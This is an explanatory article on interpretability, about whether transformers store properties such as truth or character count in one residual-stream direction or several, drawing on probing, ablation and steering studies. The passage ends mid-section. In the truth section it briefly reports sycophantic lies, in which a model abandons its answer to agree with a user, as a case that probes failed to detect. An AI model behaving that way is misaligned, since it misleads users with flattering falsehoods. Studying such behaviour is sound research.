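# When a transformer stores one property in several directions of its residual stream

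## What does it mean to say that a property is a direction?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. An influential idea in the field is that a property of the text, such as its language, its truth or the length of a word, corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. A direction is easy to find, measure and delete. But after a researcher deletes it, a newly trained classifier can often still detect the property in what remains, and quite different directions can have the same effect on the model's behavior. Word length, for example, occupies several dimensions.

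### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. The vectors pass through a stack of layers with two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one token's vector to another's. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a small network of artificial neurons, processes each token's vector separately.

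Neither kind overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in, so the vector for a token is a running sum:

h = starting vector + outputs of all attention heads so far + outputs of all MLPs so far

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) called this sum the residual stream and described it as a communication channel between layers. In the paper's terms, a component "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the vector by a matrix of learned weights, and "writes" to it when it multiplies its output by another matrix and adds the result. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

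Layers change the residual stream only by adding to it, so what one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless some component adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such cancelling in some neurons, whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights. The stream has hundreds of coordinates in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. An attention head works with far fewer, often 64 or 128, so two heads can easily write to parts of the stream that do not overlap.

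The coordinates of the residual stream have no special role. Rotating every vector in the stream and adjusting all the matrices to match would leave the model's outputs unchanged (setting aside a normalization step at the start of each layer). Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions rather than meaningful coordinates. A direction here is a vector v of length 1. The projection of an activation h on v, written h·v, is the number we get by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the products.

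### Two claims under one name

The linear representation hypothesis holds that neural networks represent features, meaning properties of the input, as directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) writes the activation as x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where x₁, x₂, … are the features' values and W₁, W₂, … are their directions. In the classic example, the word vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

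Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, later wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the definition had treated two different claims as one. The first, additivity, is that the vector for a text with two features is the sum of their separate vectors, and that a stronger feature has a longer vector. The second, one-dimensionality, is that each feature needs only one line through the space.

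Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week around a circle, which needs two dimensions. A model could still add a point on that circle to the vectors for everything else in the text, so additivity could hold even for a property that isn't a single direction. Olah considered additivity the more fundamental claim. If some features have several dimensions, most interpretability methods carry over with small changes, but if additivity failed, researchers would have to revisit basic questions such as how to think about a model's weights.

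*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, from a weak version, that some are. Circles and spirals are evidence against the strong version, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) judges it almost certainly false for transformers, though it accepts that directions approximate many features well. The evidence from circles is open to dispute, because *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that they can emerge when a network compresses features that are each one-dimensional. The weak version has plenty of support, but it is hard to refute, because success with one feature in one model tells us little about other features or models.

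A model may also represent more features than its residual stream has dimensions, which is called superposition. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so some feature directions must then overlap, and reading one feature picks up a little of the others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through a small case with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, reading along the other two gives −0.5 each, and a neuron that sets negative values to zero removes this interference. If all three are equally active, they cancel, and the result is the same as if none were active. The arrangement therefore works when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

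### The tools

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a property from activations. It computes w·h + b, where h is the activation vector, and its weight vector w is the usual candidate for the property's direction. The probe's accuracy depends heavily on how the property is defined. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues on a transformer trained on moves of the board game Othello. Probes for black against white pieces were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time, but probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99 percent.

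A steering vector is a vector v that a researcher adds to a model's activations h to change the model's behaviour. The edit is h → h + αv, where the number α sets its strength. Researchers most often compute v as a difference of means, which is the average activation on texts that have the property minus the average on texts that lack it.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with one saved from another run, then continues the computation. Any change in the output must come from the swap. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, saved activations from runs in which a model reasoned step by step and put them, one at a time, into runs in which it had to answer immediately. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, about 17 percent of these swaps led to the correct answer, averaged over 25 tasks.

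A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained, without labels, to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has an encoder vector that determines how active it is and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the sum. One latent in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and turning it up made the model write more about the bridge.

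Directional ablation removes an activation's component along one direction while the model runs. For a direction v of length 1 the formula is

h′ = h − (h·v)v

If h = (2, 1, 3) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the projection h·v is 2×0.6 + 1×0.8 + 3×0 = 2. Subtracting 2v = (1.2, 1.6, 0) from h leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6, 3), whose projection on v is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. If a researcher does this to every activation at some layer, each time multiplying v by that activation's own projection, all the activations end up with projection zero on v, so that projection can't be used to distinguish two texts.

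Ablating v leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged, so the third coordinate is still 3. It removes part of the value along any direction that partly overlaps v. Along (1, 0, 0), for example, the value drops from 2 to 0.8. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, ablating one direction leaves the 4,095 dimensions perpendicular to it unchanged.

### Reading and writing along different directions

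The vector in that formula could be the property's read direction or its write direction, which need not be the same. The read direction is the weight vector that a probe, or a component of the model, uses to detect the property. The write direction is the vector along which activations shift, on average, when the property changes.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate the point with two features, "cat" and "happy". Suppose the model writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), and that a text has cat-value 2 and happy-value 1. Its activation is 2×(1, 0) + 1×(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). Reading along the write direction of "cat" gives 2.6, which is too high because "happy" contributes 0.6. Reading with the weights (1, −0.75) gives 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, the correct value. Those weights are perpendicular to the write direction of "happy",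 so the happy-value does not affect the result, but they point about 37 degrees away from the write direction of "cat". Accurate reading requires each feature's read direction to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' write directions, but not to match its own write direction.

A trained probe does the same thing on a larger scale. Its weights must both respond to the property and cancel whatever else varies along with it, and the cancelling can have more influence on their direction. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) argues that in linear models, a distractor in the data largely determines where the weight vector points. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule, which goes back to work in neuroimaging. If v is the write direction and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations (a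 table of how much each pair of coordinates varies together), then the best linear read direction is proportional to Σ⁻¹v. The read and write directions agree for every property only if activations vary equally in all directions. The difference of means, by contrast, estimates the write direction, provided that the two sets of texts do not also differ in other ways.

An MLP neuron also has separate read and write directions. Its input weights fix the direction in the residual stream that activates it, and its output weights fix the direction it adds. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) computes one direction of each kind for groups of neurons that together define a feature. Fel and colleagues note that in a sparse autoencoder, the encoder vector acts as a read direction and the decoder vector as a write direction.

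In real models, a probe's weights and the corresponding write direction are far apart. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained probes to predict which of their saved activations would produce a correct answer when patched in. The median cosine between the probe's weights and the write direction was 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, or angles of roughly 73 and 77 degrees. They are still much closer than chance, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.016. The weights also shifted when the probe was trained on a different selection of questions. In LLaMA, the least similar pair among five versions of a probe had a median cosine of 0.82, compared with 0.99 for the difference of means.

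The gap also matters for behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a continuous range of directions, from a good detector to the difference of means, both as probes and as steering vectors. They compared pushes that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount, so that no direction could score better just by disturbing the model more. The best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing. For truthfulness and sentiment, this held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. They computed their detectors from a formula instead of training them, so the numbers do not carry over directly to every probe, but the pattern fits what Mehrafarin and Konstas measured on trained probes.

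In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) proved that the direction for measuring a concept and the direction for changing it become the same vector under a suitable rule for measuring lengths and angles. They estimated this rule from the model's output matrix. However, Lee and colleagues point out that the proof concerns only the last layer, and most probing and editing happens in earlier layers.

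Many researchers proceed as if none of this mattered much. Lee and colleagues sorted papers by how they use the linear representation hypothesis, and by far the longest list was of papers that assume it to justify probes, sparse autoencoders or steering vectors. Much of this work also makes a more specific assumption, seldom stated, that finding one direction for a property means finding where the model stores it. This is true only if the model writes the property along the direction the probe finds, no other direction can also carry the property, and the model's later layers use the direction found. On the last condition, Shi and colleagues warn that recovering a direction does not by itself establish how the network uses it.

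## In what ways can one property occupy several directions?

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, ablated the direction that a probe had found and then trained a new probe, which read the property as well as the first one had in every setting. At least five arrangements could leave a property fully or partly readable after such an ablation, so this result doesn't show that the model keeps a spare copy of the property. The arrangements have different consequences for explaining or editing the model.

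- Redundant copies: several directions each carry the whole property, and the copies can vary, or components can read them, independently.
- Distributed code: several directions each carry a weak trace of the property, and accurate reading needs many of them.
- Multi-dimensional feature: the property's values lie on a curve or surface, like the hours on a clock face, that no single direction captures.
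- Compound property: one name covers several related properties, each with its own direction.
- Different directions at different layers: the model writes the property along one direction early on and along another later.

### Two copies or one diagonal direction?

Take a residual stream with only two coordinates, and a property y that is +1 for some texts and −1 for others. One attention head writes y to the first coordinate and another head writes it to the second, so the activation is always

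h = (y, y)

Ablating a single direction can remove y from h = (y, y), even though both coordinates contain it. For the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2, the projection h·v is √2·y, and subtracting √2·y times v gives (y, y) − (y, y) = (0, 0). Ablating the first coordinate instead gives (0, y), and a refitted probe reads y from the second coordinate without error, which makes it look as if h holds two copies.

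If two coordinates of the residual stream each hold a copy of y, the activations are (y, y). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same vectors become (√2·y, 0), so one coordinate carries y and the other is always zero. Since the coordinates of the residual stream have no special role, these activations alone can't show whether the model has two copies of y or one diagonal direction.

The two copies count as separate if they can vary independently. Suppose the first head fails on some texts, so that the activation there is (0, y). Ablating the diagonal then leaves (−y/2, y/2), from which y can still be read. The copies also count as separate if different components read them. If a later head reads only the first coordinate and an MLP neuron reads only the second, ablating the first coordinate disables the head but not the neuron. This is true even if the two coordinates are always equal,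 so a researcher would have to inspect the weights or intervene on the model to tell whether different components read the copies.

Even if ablating one direction stops linear probes from detecting a property, the model may have stored that property in several directions. For any property with two values, ablating the difference of means between the two groups of texts defeats every linear probe, however many copies exist. The ablation makes the two group averages equal, and a linear probe trained in the usual way then does no better than a constant guess.

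*Ablate and Rescue* (2026) describes a more direct test for an unusual kind of transformer with several parallel residual streams. The experimenters set two streams to zero, restore one, and measure how much this repairs the model's output. If restoring either stream repairs most of the damage, the two are redundant. If restoring either one alone repairs little, they carry complementary parts. This architecture determines what counts as a separate stream, but in an ordinary transformer the researcher has to choose the directions first, and the result can depend on that choice, as the (y, y) example shows.

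### Many weak signals

A copy is good enough to use alone. In a distributed code no single part is. Suppose 25 coordinates each hold

hᵢ = y + noise

where y is again +1 or −1, and the noise is independent in each coordinate, bell-shaped, and has a standard deviation of 3. The noise stands for everything else in the text that moves that coordinate. The sign of one coordinate gives the right answer about 63 percent of the time, because the noise is three times as large as the signal. Averaging all 25 leaves y as it was but divides the noise by √25 = 5, to 0.6, and the accuracy rises to about 95 percent.

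If a researcher ablates one of the 25 coordinates, a refitted probe averages the other 24 and loses less than half a percentage point of accuracy. With nine coordinates left, the probe is right 84 percent of the time, and with one left, 63 percent. If the coordinates were perfect copies, accuracy would stay at 100 percent until the last one was ablated and then drop to chance. A single ablation and refit can therefore hardly distinguish copies from a distributed code, but a long series of ablations can.

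Steering also differs, because pushing one coordinate from −1 to +1 moves the average of the 25 by only 0.08. A component that reads the average will barely respond.

The diagonal problem also arises here, because the average is, up to scale, the projection onto the direction (1, …, 1)/5. Ablating that direction removes all trace of y and leaves only differences between the coordinates' noise. So this code is distributed over 25 coordinates and also lies along one direction. A code is distributed only relative to a particular set of directions, such as those that individual neurons or heads write. The calculation also assumes that the noise is independent across coordinates. If all 25 coordinates shared the same noise, averaging would leave accuracy at 63 percent.

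### A clock face

Suppose an activation stores the hour as a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ), where θ is 30 degrees times the hour. Twelve o'clock is at (1, 0), three o'clock at (0, 1) and six o'clock at (−1, 0). Ablating the sine coordinate leaves only the cosine, which is 0.5 for both 2 and 10 o'clock and 0 for both 3 and 9. Only 12 and 6 still have unique values. The other ten hours form five pairs with the same cosine, so the best guess is right 7 times in 12 on average.

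The hour is now only partly readable. A refitted probe can still perfectly separate hours near 12 from hours near 6, but it does no better than chance at telling hours from 1 to 5 apart from hours from 7 to 11.

No single steering vector works for every hour either. Moving from 3 to 12 o'clock requires adding (1, −1), while moving from 9 to 12 requires adding (1, 1). An edit has to rotate the point or set it to a specific position. *Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces* uses the second method. It models a many-valued concept as a flat region of several dimensions and steers by sampling points from it, which produces varied outputs that all relate to the concept.

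Two unrelated properties also take two dimensions to plot, so needing two dimensions doesn't show that something is a single property. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter test in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. A feature is reducible if rotating and shifting the axes can split it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that are never active together. Their examples are latitude and longitude, which are independent, and dog breeds, with one direction per breed, which don't occur together. The clock face is irreducible because knowing that the cosine is 0.5 leaves only two possible values for the sine, and rotating the axes doesn't make the coordinates independent. Under softened versions of these criteria, the weekday circle in GPT-2 looked less reducible than typical groups of sparse autoencoder latents.

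Chris Olah, writing for Anthropic, suggested that if a model put midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, this would be further evidence for one continuous feature rather than a collection of one-dimensional features that occur together. Engels and colleagues found that times of day shift the weekday point towards the neighbouring day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured this shift in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved the point by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as an irrelevant phrase such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Steering around the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted in sentences about, for example, a train's departure, but a push of equal size off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

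When Gupta and colleagues moved an early-layer activation steadily around the weekday circle, the model's output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. Weekdays therefore still occupy a plane, but as seven separate states. We shouldn't expect a steering vector that stops halfway between two days to produce a time between them.

### One name for several properties, or one property that moves

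A compound property can look like a single property when its parts give the same answer on every test sentence. If every sentence is affirmative, "this sentence is true" and "this sentence would be true without any 'not' in it" have the same answer, and a probe can use either. Separating them requires texts where the answers differ. Ablating one of the directions should then make the property harder to read on some kinds of text but not on others.

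A property can occupy different directions at different layers. Suppose layer 5 writes it along direction a, and layer 12 cancels a and writes b instead. Ablating a after layer 5 removes the property there and may stop layer 12 from writing b, but ablating a after layer 12 has no effect. If layer 12 adds b without cancelling a, later layers have redundant copies of the property.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained truth probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For simple facts, the early-layer probes pointed in different directions, while the late-layer probes were much more alike. This is limited evidence that the truth direction moves between layers, because the distractors that a probe has to cancel may also differ between layers.

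The table gives the expected results for each case. "One direction" means the direction of a single part, such as one copy or one coordinate of the clock.

| Case | Ablating one direction | Refitting a probe | Steering along one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant copies | Little effect on components that read another copy | Full recovery until the last copy is gone | Changes only what reads that copy |
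| Distributed code | Slight loss | Nearly full recovery, with a gradual decline as ablations add up | Weak effect |
| Multi-dimensional feature | Some values become confused with each other | Recovers some distinctions but not others | Right for some starting values, wrong for others |
| Compound property | Damage on some kinds of text | Recovers the related properties that remain | Works in some contexts |
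| Different directions at different layers | Large effect at one layer, little at another | No recovery at the first layer; possible recovery later | Works near the layer that supplied the vector |

Real properties can fit several rows at once. Truth does, and researchers have studied it more closely than most.

### Truth and negation

Probes trained on affirmative statements often fail on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. They took true and false statements on six topics, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", added a negated version of each, and recorded activations at the final token in layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B. They then fitted the formula

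activation ≈ topic average + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G carries the truth of the whole statement. The direction t_P carries the product τ·p, which is the truth value of the statement with any "not" removed. Truth in this layer therefore combines two related but distinct properties.

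The measure of success was the AUROC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. Chance is 0.5, and 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one. The AUROC along t_G was 0.98 for affirmative and negated statements together. The AUROC along t_P was near 1 for affirmative statements and near 0 for negated ones.

The formula also predicts when a probe trained on affirmative statements will fail on negated ones. Changing a statement from false to true moves its activation along t_G + t_P if the statement is affirmative and along t_G − t_P if it is negated. The dot product of these two vectors is |t_G|² − |t_P|², so the probe's direction points roughly the right way for negated statements if t_G is longer than t_P, and the wrong way if it is shorter.

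Poulis and colleagues found both situations in one model. In layer 7, t_P explained about 38 percent of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10 percent, and probes trained on affirmative statements got negated ones backwards. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, t_P and t_G each explained about 33 percent. By the middle layers, t_G dominated and the probes generalized well. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes the model partway through a transition. We would expect this if the model first assesses the claim and then takes the "not" into account, though they didn't test that mechanism.

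Bürger and colleagues claimed that truth has at least two dimensions. After they projected out both t_G and t_P, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities but failed on other topics, so some topic-specific information evidently remained. Separating t_G from the rest still helped detect lies. A detector built on it correctly classified 94 percent of 104 clear lies and honest replies in role-play scenarios, compared with 79 percent for an ordinary logistic probe.

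### Are "true" and "false" opposites?

Most truth probes treat falsehood as the negative end of the truth direction. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested this assumption in 16 models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They added a third class of statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which are neither true nor false as far as a model could have learned. They trained separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither", each to distinguish its class from the other two.

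If truth and falsehood were opposites, the "is true" and "is false" directions would lie on one line and have an effective rank of 1. Two perpendicular directions of equal length would have an effective rank of 2. The average effective rank was 1.73 for probes that used only the last token and 1.93 for the best-performing probes, which could use every token in the sentence. Probes trained only on true and false statements tended to classify the invented statements as true or false with high confidence.

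The invented statements seem to need their own direction. It is less clear whether truth and falsehood are opposites, because the training set-up alone can make their directions less opposed. Suppose true statements sit at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 3), so that truth and falsehood are exact opposites. The difference of means between true statements and the rest is (1.5, −1.5), and between false statements and the rest it is (−1.5, −1.5). These two directions are perpendicular because both point partly away from the invented statements. The best-performing probes also had to distinguish the end of a claim from the words before it, which gives them something else in common.

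Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad measured how much more a push along each direction changed the probability of the correct ending than that of a random ending. On their standardised scale, the effect was 0.44 for the "is true" direction, 0.41 for the direction from Bürger and colleagues' method and 0.16 for a difference of means. The first two directions steered about equally well despite coming from quite different training procedures, so the steering results don't settle the matter.

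### One axis against a full probe

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) tested how much of truth a single axis captures. Vicidomini used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." Subtracting one sentence's activation from the other's cancels the shared topic, and the dominant direction of these differences is the truth axis. Vicidomini compared this axis with a logistic probe on the full activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B, scoring both on held-out pairs.

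| Material | Single axis | Full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact, many of them obscure | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA, mixed | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

Vicidomini concludes that truth is less concentrated on one direction when the model doesn't know the facts, and that the direction varies with the kind of material. The evidence for the first claim is thin. The gap grows by only 0.011 from common to obscure facts, while Vicidomini puts the sampling error of a single score at about 0.022 for 250 pairs. The comparison across 14 models doesn't add much support. Of the two Gemma models, the one that could complete slightly fewer facts had by far the smaller gap, 0.007 against 0.098.

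The jump to 0.203 on mixed material is much larger than the noise. But the full probe also reads along a single direction, and it can outperform the axis by cancelling distractors as well as by combining several truth directions. We therefore can't infer the number of truth dimensions from the gap.

Other results in the study are better evidence that truth is compound. An axis fitted to affirmative statements scored 0.981 on affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones, an almost complete reversal. The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415, so by the formula above t_P was longer than t_G in this layer. Vicidomini also fitted separate axes for 33 kinds of fact, such as a person's mother tongue. The pattern of angles between these axes correlated positively in all 91 pairs of the 14 models, with a mean of 0.80 after correction for measurement error. If the differences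 between the axes were only noise, the patterns wouldn't correlate across models.

Vicidomini's result depended heavily on reading the activation at the full stop that ended each sentence. Without the full stop, the last token was the answer word, and the average gap across six models fell from 0.094 to 0.016. Truth then looked one-dimensional, but the axis largely reflected which word came last.

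### General and specific truth directions

A compound property can also have a direction that works for all its parts. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on one kind generally worked on the others. Almost all of them failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its original answer to agree with a user, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Yet a probe trained on all the kinds of data together worked well on each. Poor transfer between two narrow probes therefore doesn't rule out a shared direction, because each probe can fit its own training data with a different one.

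They then removed the shared direction, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated the process. Probes along each of the first five directions, all perpendicular to each other, detected every kind of truth with high accuracy. After further removals, new probes worked well on the kind of truth they were trained on but were near chance on the others. So truth here seems to be a compound property with some redundancy, although the (y, y) example shows that a property can be readable from several directions without being stored in several copies.

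Different directions worked best for reading and for steering. On 1,024 factual questions put to Llama 3.1 8B, Ying and colleagues measured how much pushing along each direction widened the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and a wrong one. The specific directions widened it by 0.05 on average, and the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which would lower its score on a test of factual knowledge. The effects were small, and mostly changed the size of the gap without changing which answer was more probable.

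## Is length stored in one direction or several?

Length is convenient for studying this question because researchers can compute it exactly for any text. In 2023 Neel Nanda posted *Mech Interp Puzzle 2*, an early puzzle about ablation that used length. It concerns embeddings, a model's starting vectors for its roughly 50,000 tokens. Nanda fitted a linear regression from each token's embedding to the number of characters in the token, leaving out oddities such as a token made of 512 spaces. The regression recovered the number very cleanly. Nanda concluded that length has its own direction, so adding the same vector takes an embedding from three characters to four, or from four to five.

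A model could use token lengths to predict where lines end in text that wraps at a fixed width, such as source code or old emails. Eric Michaud, a doctoral student at MIT, tested this in Pythia-70M, a small model that predicts newlines in roughly the right places. Michaud found that ablating the length direction in the embeddings had little or no effect on the predicted newlines, and that adding it made no significant difference either. Michaud asked whether several directions might represent token length. Someone who had studied another model replied that intervening on its token-length direction "mattered a lot for ending lines after 80 characters", but also wondered whether there were multiple directions.

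Neither comment gives the size of an effect, so the evidence for the puzzle is informal. To judge whether several directions explain it, we need to know how a model uses token lengths. Two years later, researchers at Anthropic worked this out in detail for a much larger model.

### Four quantities in one line of text

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. They rewrapped passages of ordinary prose, each to a fixed width between 15 and 150 characters. The text doesn't state the width, so the model has to infer it from earlier lines. By the third line, it predicted newlines in the correct positions with high probability.

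One of their examples is the Gettysburg Address wrapped at 40 characters. The third line is "a new nation, conceived in Liberty, and". After the model has read "and", four different lengths matter:

| Quantity | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Token length | Characters in the current token, with its leading space | 4 |
| Character count | Characters since the last newline | 39 |
| Line width | The most characters a line can hold | 40 |
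| Characters remaining | Line width minus character count | 1 |

The next word, "dedicated", needs ten characters including its space, so the line has to end here.

Gurnee and colleagues found that each of the four quantities lies on its own curve in a few dimensions, which makes each a multi-dimensional feature. They studied the character count most closely.

### The character count lies on a curve

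Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150. If the model stored the count along one direction, the 150 averages would lie on a straight line. They form a twisting curve, which looks like a helix in its three largest dimensions, and six dimensions capture 95 percent of the variance between them. A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, which means that its predictions accounted for 98.5 percent of the variation in the count. A high R² is therefore not enough to conclude that the model stores the count along the probe's direction.

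A spiral staircase shows how a linear probe can succeed on such a curve. You can tell exactly how far along the staircase a step is from its height alone, so a probe that reads only height has an R² of 1. But each step also has a horizontal position, which a component of the model could use instead.

The probe's accuracy did not reveal the extra dimensions. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, an R² of 0.985 would correspond to a typical error of about 5 characters. Gurnee and colleagues also trained a classifier with a separate output for every count, which could use the whole curve, and its typical error was 5 characters too.

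They found the same curve with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. Ten of its latents track the character count. Each responds to only one stretch of the line, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65, so the ten are not copies of the full count. The stretches get longer later in the line. For most character counts, two latents are active, and as the line grows, one weakens while the next strengthens. The sum of the ten latents' directions, weighted by their activity, closely matches the curve.

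Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a curve gives the model better resolution than a line. With 150 evenly spaced points along one direction, either neighbouring points are very close together or the last vector is very long. The normalization step at the start of each layer makes this worse, because it rescales long and short vectors to a similar size. On a curve, all the vectors can have similar lengths while neighbours stay distinguishable. To fit 150 points into six dimensions, however, the curve has to bend back towards itself, so a probe for one count also responds faintly to distant counts. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing.

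### How attention heads build the curve

Several attention heads compute the character count together. Heads in the first layer each make a rough estimate from the number of tokens in the line. For the first few tokens after a newline, a head puts all its attention on the newline, and later it spreads its attention over recent tokens. One head switches after about four tokens. The amount of attention on the newline therefore indicates how many tokens the line contains. The head converts the token count into characters at about four per token, then adjusts the result if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

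Each first-layer head writes along a nearly straight line, but the outputs of different heads change at different points. Suppose head A's output grows from 0 to 1 over the first five tokens and then stays there, while head B's output grows from 0 to 1 over the next five. If A writes along (1, 0) and B along (0, 1), their sum moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1), so its path bends even though each head's output follows a straight line. With more heads, the path becomes a smoother curve in more dimensions.

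The summed output of five first-layer heads predicted the count with an R² of 0.93. Eleven heads from the first two layers raised this to 0.97, because second-layer heads use token lengths to refine the first estimate. Each head therefore writes only part of the count. Ablating one head's output should reduce the count's precision more in some parts of the line than in others.

### Why the comparison needs more than one direction

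The model next has to compare the character count with the line width, which it stores on the newline tokens. An attention head can do this because its attention scores are dot products between a vector computed from the current token and one computed from each earlier token.

If count c and width w each lay on a single direction, the dot product would be proportional to c × w. For any given width, this product just keeps growing with the count, and nothing special happens as the line fills up. Now suppose that both quantities lie on a circle, at angles θ_c and θ_w. The dot product is

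cos θ_c · cos θ_w + sin θ_c · sin θ_w = cos(θ_c − θ_w)

which is largest when the two angles match. Rotating one of the circles slightly moves this peak to where the count is a little below the width.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the real curves. The heads' weights rotate the count curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, and the heads attend strongly to the newline as the line nears its end. The same head works for many widths.

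One such head isn't enough, because its output is similar when 5 characters remain and when 17 remain. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and their outputs add up to a curve that represents the number of characters remaining. Two dimensions capture 92 percent of the curve's variance.

In the final step, the model compares the characters remaining, i, with the length of the predicted next word, j. About 90 percent of the way through the model, the two quantities occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces, which makes them easier to compare. If we simplify each subspace to a single direction, using perpendicular unit vectors a and b, the activation contains i·a + j·b. Reading it along a − b gives i − j, which is negative exactly when the word doesn't fit. If the model wrote both lengths along the same direction, it could read only their sum.

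On real text, a flat boundary based on the average activations predicted whether a newline should come next with an AUROC of 0.91. Some of the error arises because the next word the model predicts sometimes differs from the one in the text.

### Does the model use these directions?

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the curve matters for the model's predictions by ablating its largest dimensions at one early layer. As a control, they ablated random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. Ablating the character-count subspace made predictions much worse when the next token was a newline and had little effect otherwise. The small effect on other predictions is more informative than the random control, because a few random dimensions usually contain far less of the activations' variance than dimensions chosen for their variance.

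They also changed the count without deleting it. In a prompt whose last line had reached 42 characters, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count c:

h′ = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

The researchers applied the edit to the last two tokens at three neighbouring early layers, giving the second-to-last token a correspondingly smaller count. The edit changed whether the model predicted a newline or the next word, "aluminum". Replacing only the part of the activation in the six-dimensional subspace was enough to control the line break in that prompt, though fewer dimensions might also be enough. A similar replacement in the two-dimensional subspace for characters remaining also worked.

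Gurnee and colleagues also used what they knew about the heads to predict a failure. Some of the counting heads, which normally attend from one newline to the previous one, also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt drew these heads' attention away from the previous newline and disrupted the newline prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

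*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes a helix-like curve for the character count in Llama 3.1 8B, so the curve is not unique to Claude. Ablating the curve's top three dimensions at layer 5 sharply increased line-breaking errors at every width tested.

None of these experiments rules out a second copy of the count elsewhere in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues did not train a new probe after the ablation. But if a second copy exists, it doesn't fully compensate for the loss of the first, because the ablation made the model's newline predictions worse.

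### What this explains about the 2023 puzzle

Michaud's result has at least three possible explanations besides redundant copies, and the Claude study makes each of them more plausible.

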